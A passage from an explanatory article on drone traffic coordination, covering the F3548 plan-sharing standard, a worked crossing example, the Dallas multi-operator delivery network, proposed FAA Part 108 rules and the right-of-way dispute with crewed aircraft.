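3. The provider gets the full plans from the other providers and compares them with its own. Two plans conflict if a block from each shares at least one point in space and their time periods overlap.
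4. The provider files its own plan, together with the current version number of every nearby plan. A plan gets a new version number whenever it changes. If a number is missing or out of date, the directory refuses the filing.
5. If the drone later leaves its blocks, its provider tells the providers of nearby flights.

The version numbers stop two providers from both reserving the same airspace when they check it at the same moment and both find it free. Under F3548, the second to file gets a refusal because its list lacks the first one's new plan. InterUSS, an open-source project that supplies software for these networks, has a test for this refusal.

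Regulators decide which flights have priority and whether flights of equal priority may overlap. If overlap isn't allowed, the plan filed first takes precedence. F3548 leaves each provider to decide how to avoid a conflict. A plan includes a priority level but doesn't otherwise indicate the reason for the flight, so a company can share it without revealing much about its business.

### Two drones and one crossing

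Suppose drone A flies east and drone B flies north, both at 15 metres a second and between 60 and 80 metres above the ground. Their routes cross over a car park, where B is due at 10:01:50 and A at 10:02:00. If both kept to schedule, A would still be 150 metres away when B crossed, but if B ran ten seconds late, they would meet.

Each provider reserves a block that extends 150 metres on either side of the crossing. A drone needs ten seconds to reach the middle of the block and another ten to leave it, and each provider adds a margin of 15 seconds before and after.

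| Flight | Passes the crossing | Reserves the block |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10:02:00 | 10:01:35 to 10:02:25 |
| B, as first planned | 10:01:50 | 10:01:25 to 10:02:15 |
| B, leaving 61 seconds later | 10:02:51 | 10:02:26 to 10:03:16 |

The first two reservations overlap for 40 seconds, so they conflict. A's provider filed first, so B's provider has to change its plan. If B leaves 61 seconds later, its reservation starts one second after A's ends. B could also leave on time and fly between 85 and 105 metres. If both drones were punctual enough for margins of five seconds, B would only need to leave 41 seconds later, so more punctual flying leaves more room for everyone.

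Suppose B takes the later slot and a gust blows A out of its block. A's provider marks the flight as "nonconforming" and adds a block that covers where A might go. B's provider receives a notice and can ask for A's live position. Anyone who files a new plan has to avoid A's extra block as well. If A returns to its original block, its flight goes back to normal. If it stays out too long or its operator loses control, the flight becomes "contingent" and can't return to normal.

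F3548 leaves B's operator to take whatever action it thinks necessary in the meantime, which could mean slowing down, turning back or carrying on.

### How the Dallas companies put it into use

As deliveries around Dallas grew in late 2023 and early 2024, seven operators started a joint project to use F3548 in real flights. CANSO's *Wing Simulating Sharing the Dallas Skies* lists them as DroneUp, Flytrex, Manna, Prime Air, UPS Flight Forward, Wing and Zipline. An eighth company, ANRA Technologies, provides the service to operators that don't run their own. Its founder told Commercial UAV News (*A Closer Look at the Dallas-Fort Worth UTM Key Site*, 2024) that Wing and Manna made the first live flight that June, with Manna using ANRA's software.

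The regulator had given the companies a reason to volunteer. In 2023 the FAA added collisions between drones to the risks its safety policy covers, according to Unmanned Airspace's *MAAP*, which summarises a Virginia Tech report on the project. A company that wanted to fly long distances over a rival's delivery area then presumably had to show how it would avoid the rival's drones. In July 2024 the FAA accepted Wing's and Zipline's services as a way to reduce that risk, and later that year it accepted DroneUp's and ANRA's. The FAA thus gave a voluntary standard regulatory weight without requiring everyone to follow it.

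Contracts cover what the standard leaves out. The Global UTM Association, an industry body, published a template for data-sharing agreements. Unmanned Airspace's *GUTMA releases USS data sharing and governance agreement template* reports that Switzerland's aviation authority led the drafting and that the FAA and companies such as Wing, Zipline and Flytrex took part. The American agreement sets rules for joining, participating and resolving disputes, according to Virginia Tech's *First management system for drone traffic soars* (2025). One committee handles administration and new members, and another handles technical changes.

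Every provider that signs has a representative on the committees. The FAA and NASA observe, according to a paper the US government submitted to ICAO, *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM) Activities in the United States* (2025). Newcomers must pass tests that show their software works with everyone else's. Butterworth-Hayes (2025) reports in *One year on* that they get 60 days for this, with an automatic 30-day extension, and that some still missed the deadline. Competitors therefore have a say in who joins the network, which could become a problem if permission to fly ever depends on membership.

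The network had 17 members by January 2026. In January and February, Flytrex and Wing made about 8,000 deliveries in overlapping airspace at two sites near Dallas, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Results are in from the first US automated UTM service for simultaneous operations* (2026). The two companies flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days, and at one site a Wing base was 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's area. They reported no airspace conflicts.

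The companies reported these figures themselves, and the Flytrex manager who called them "a proof of concept for the entire industry" also co-chairs the network's technical committee (McNabb, 2026, *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery*). The figures are good evidence that rivals' software can exchange plans thousands of times a month. They are weaker evidence about safety, because F3548 defines a conflict as an overlap between two plans, so a count of zero presumably means only that the software kept the plans from overlapping.

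Collisions would probably have been rare even without coordination. *Safety Benefit Analysis of Conformance Monitoring for Situation Awareness in UTM* (Xue, Kuo and colleagues, 2025), by NASA researchers and their partners, uses one collision per 10,000 flight hours as a middle assumption for drones that don't coordinate. At that rate, 8,000 deliveries would have led to 0.8 expected collisions even if each had lasted an hour, and most deliveries take minutes.

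Butterworth-Hayes found no major safety incidents in the network's first year, but on rare occasions one company's system failed and others couldn't get new flights authorised. Refusing authorisation is cautious, because nobody can check a new flight against plans they can't obtain. However, it allows a fault in one company's software to keep its competitors' drones on the ground. The FAA's *UFT Final Report*, on field tests in 2023, had already listed the handling of unavailable providers as a gap.

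### What the law requires

US law already requires most drones to broadcast an identification number, their position, altitude and speed, and usually the location of their control station. The FAA has fully enforced this remote identification rule since March 2024. Anyone nearby can receive the broadcast on a phone, but only the authorities can match the number to an owner. The broadcast has a short range and doesn't include where the drone is going next.

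In August 2025 the FAA proposed two sets of rules that would add flight plans to what companies must share. Part 108 would replace case-by-case permission for flights beyond the operator's sight with general rules, and would require operators to plan flights in advance so that they stay apart. Under Part 146, the FAA would certify the service providers, which would then answer to the regulator as well as to the other signatories.

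The final rule is late. An executive order set a deadline of 1 February 2026, according to DroneXL, a trade news site. The FAA sent the rule to the White House for review on 10 July. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the review was still under way, four days before a deadline Congress had set. The final text isn't public, so the changes from the proposal are unknown.

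The EU's U-space rules have applied since January 2023. Each country decides where to create U-space airspace. Drone operators must use a certified provider and get an authorisation for each flight, but only within that airspace. Providers handle requests in the order they arrive, except that flights such as police and medical missions come first. The law therefore sets the order of priority, which F3548 leaves to regulators.

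### Who gives way to a plane that doesn't broadcast?

Many crewed aircraft carry ADS-B Out, a transmitter that broadcasts their position. A drone can receive this signal and use it to keep clear. US law requires the transmitter mainly in busy airspace, and many older and recreational aircraft don't have one. In the United States today, a drone must give way to a crewed aircraft whether or not that aircraft broadcasts its position.

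The proposed Part 108 would change this. Drones would have "presumptive right-of-way over manned aircraft" in some cases, according to an FAA description quoted by DroneXL. A pilot who doesn't broadcast their position through ADS-B Out or an approved alternative would have to yield to a drone. There are exceptions for aircraft taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport, flying in the controlled airspace around busier airports, or flying over the most densely populated areas.

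| Rules | Must drones share plans? | What about a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, now | Only as part of some approvals | The drone gives way |
| United States, proposed Part 108 | Yes | The aircraft gives way, with exceptions |
| EU, in U-space airspace | Yes | It must make its position available electronically, unless air traffic control is handling it |

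More than half of the roughly 3,100 substantive comments on the proposal dealt with this question. General aviation groups, owners of experimental aircraft and airline pilots' associations objected because their members would have to buy equipment or lose a priority that crewed aircraft have always had.

They also make the practical argument that a pilot can yield only to something she can see, and a delivery drone is small. If she is flying at 50 metres a second towards a drone that is flying towards her at 25, and first sees it at 600 metres, she has 600/75 = 8 seconds before they meet. FAA guidance says a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to spot another aircraft, recognise the danger and turn away.

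Drone operators argue that a drone has the same difficulty. To detect an aircraft that doesn't broadcast, it needs cameras, microphones or radar, which add weight and cost. A crewed aircraft can carry a transmitter more easily. Below 400 feet, where these drones would fly, most planes are taking off or landing, so they would often fall under an exception.

But police, medical and crop-spraying aircraft regularly fly low away from airports. Writing for a helicopter industry association, Harrison (2026) asks in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* whether the final rule will give everyone already in this airspace an equivalent level of safety. Ryan also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies, found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

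The pilots have the better argument on safety. Requiring them to yield to drones they can't see may settle who is to blame after a collision, but it does little to prevent one. It would help mainly by pushing pilots to buy transmitters. The Pilot Institute (a training company) and several aviation groups asked the FAA to require every aircraft to broadcast instead, which would put transmitters in aircraft more directly. Someone would still have to pay for them, and the owner of an old two-seater can afford one less easily than a delivery company can.

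The Dallas flights can't settle the dispute. ANRA's founder said that they take place in an area where crewed aircraft must carry ADS-B.

### When plans fail

The directory checks that a provider has the latest version of everyone else's plans, but it can't check that the provider's own plan is accurate. F3548 requires monitoring that compares flights with plans over time and warns operators whose drones often stray. That should catch poor navigation, but it is less likely to catch a company that reserves more airspace than it needs, because its drones would stay inside their blocks. If the first plan filed gets priority, such a company could keep its rivals out of the best routes. ASTM set no fairness rules in the 2021 version, but it did require record-keeping that could inform later versions.

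Some aircraft don't take part. A hobbyist's drone may broadcast its identity and position, but its flight isn't in the directory, so no provider can plan around it. ASTM estimates that planning ahead makes collisions between participating drones roughly 100 to 1,000 times less likely, depending mainly on how many drones take part and how often they deviate from their plans.

Xue and colleagues worked out how rarely drones must stray for planning alone to be enough. If one flight in *x* leaves its plan, the chance that a given flight has an unreliable block is about 1/(2*x*). For *m* flights in an hour, they put the chance that every pair of plans is reliable at

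1 − 1/(2*x*), to the power *m*(*m* − 1).

Their target is one collision per 10 million flight hours, a thousandth of the assumed risk without coordination. The plans can therefore be unreliable at most one time in 1,000, which requires approximately

*x* ≥ 500 × *m*(*m* − 1).

With two flights an hour, the model allows one flight in 1,000 to stray. With five it allows one in 10,000, and with ten, one in 45,000. The model overstates the risk by assuming that a single stray drone removes the protection from every flight, but understates it by assuming that drones which keep to their plans never collide. Still, 8,000 deliveries are too few to show that drones stray only once in 45,000 flights, and the reported Dallas results don't include how often drones strayed.

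Xue and colleagues conclude that when drones stray more often than that, operators also need live warnings about them. F3548 provides for these warnings, but in September 2025 the US government's paper still listed them among the features to be added to the American network. In some places where companies shared their plans, B's provider may therefore not yet have been able to learn of A's gust this way.

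Somebody still has to act on a warning, but F3548 expressly excludes avoiding action in flight. It has no equivalent of the coordinated "climb" and "descend" instructions that airliners' collision-avoidance units give their pilots. A provider can refuse to file a new flight but can't stop another company's drone already in the air.

Authorities can mark a block of airspace as closed in the network, for example around a rescue helicopter. Providers must pass the restriction on, but operators are responsible for complying with it. In the EU, a provider must also update or withdraw a flight's authorisation when a new restriction affects it, though someone still has to turn the drone round.

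The proposed Part 108 favours highly automated drones with simple controls, and the drone maker DJI warned that it would sideline pilots who fly by hand. Simple controls let a supervisor order many drones home at once, but they are less useful if the route home crosses a closed block and she can't steer. If a medical helicopter has to land where six companies are delivering, each company has to move its own drones, and the helicopter's pilot can't directly order any of them aside.
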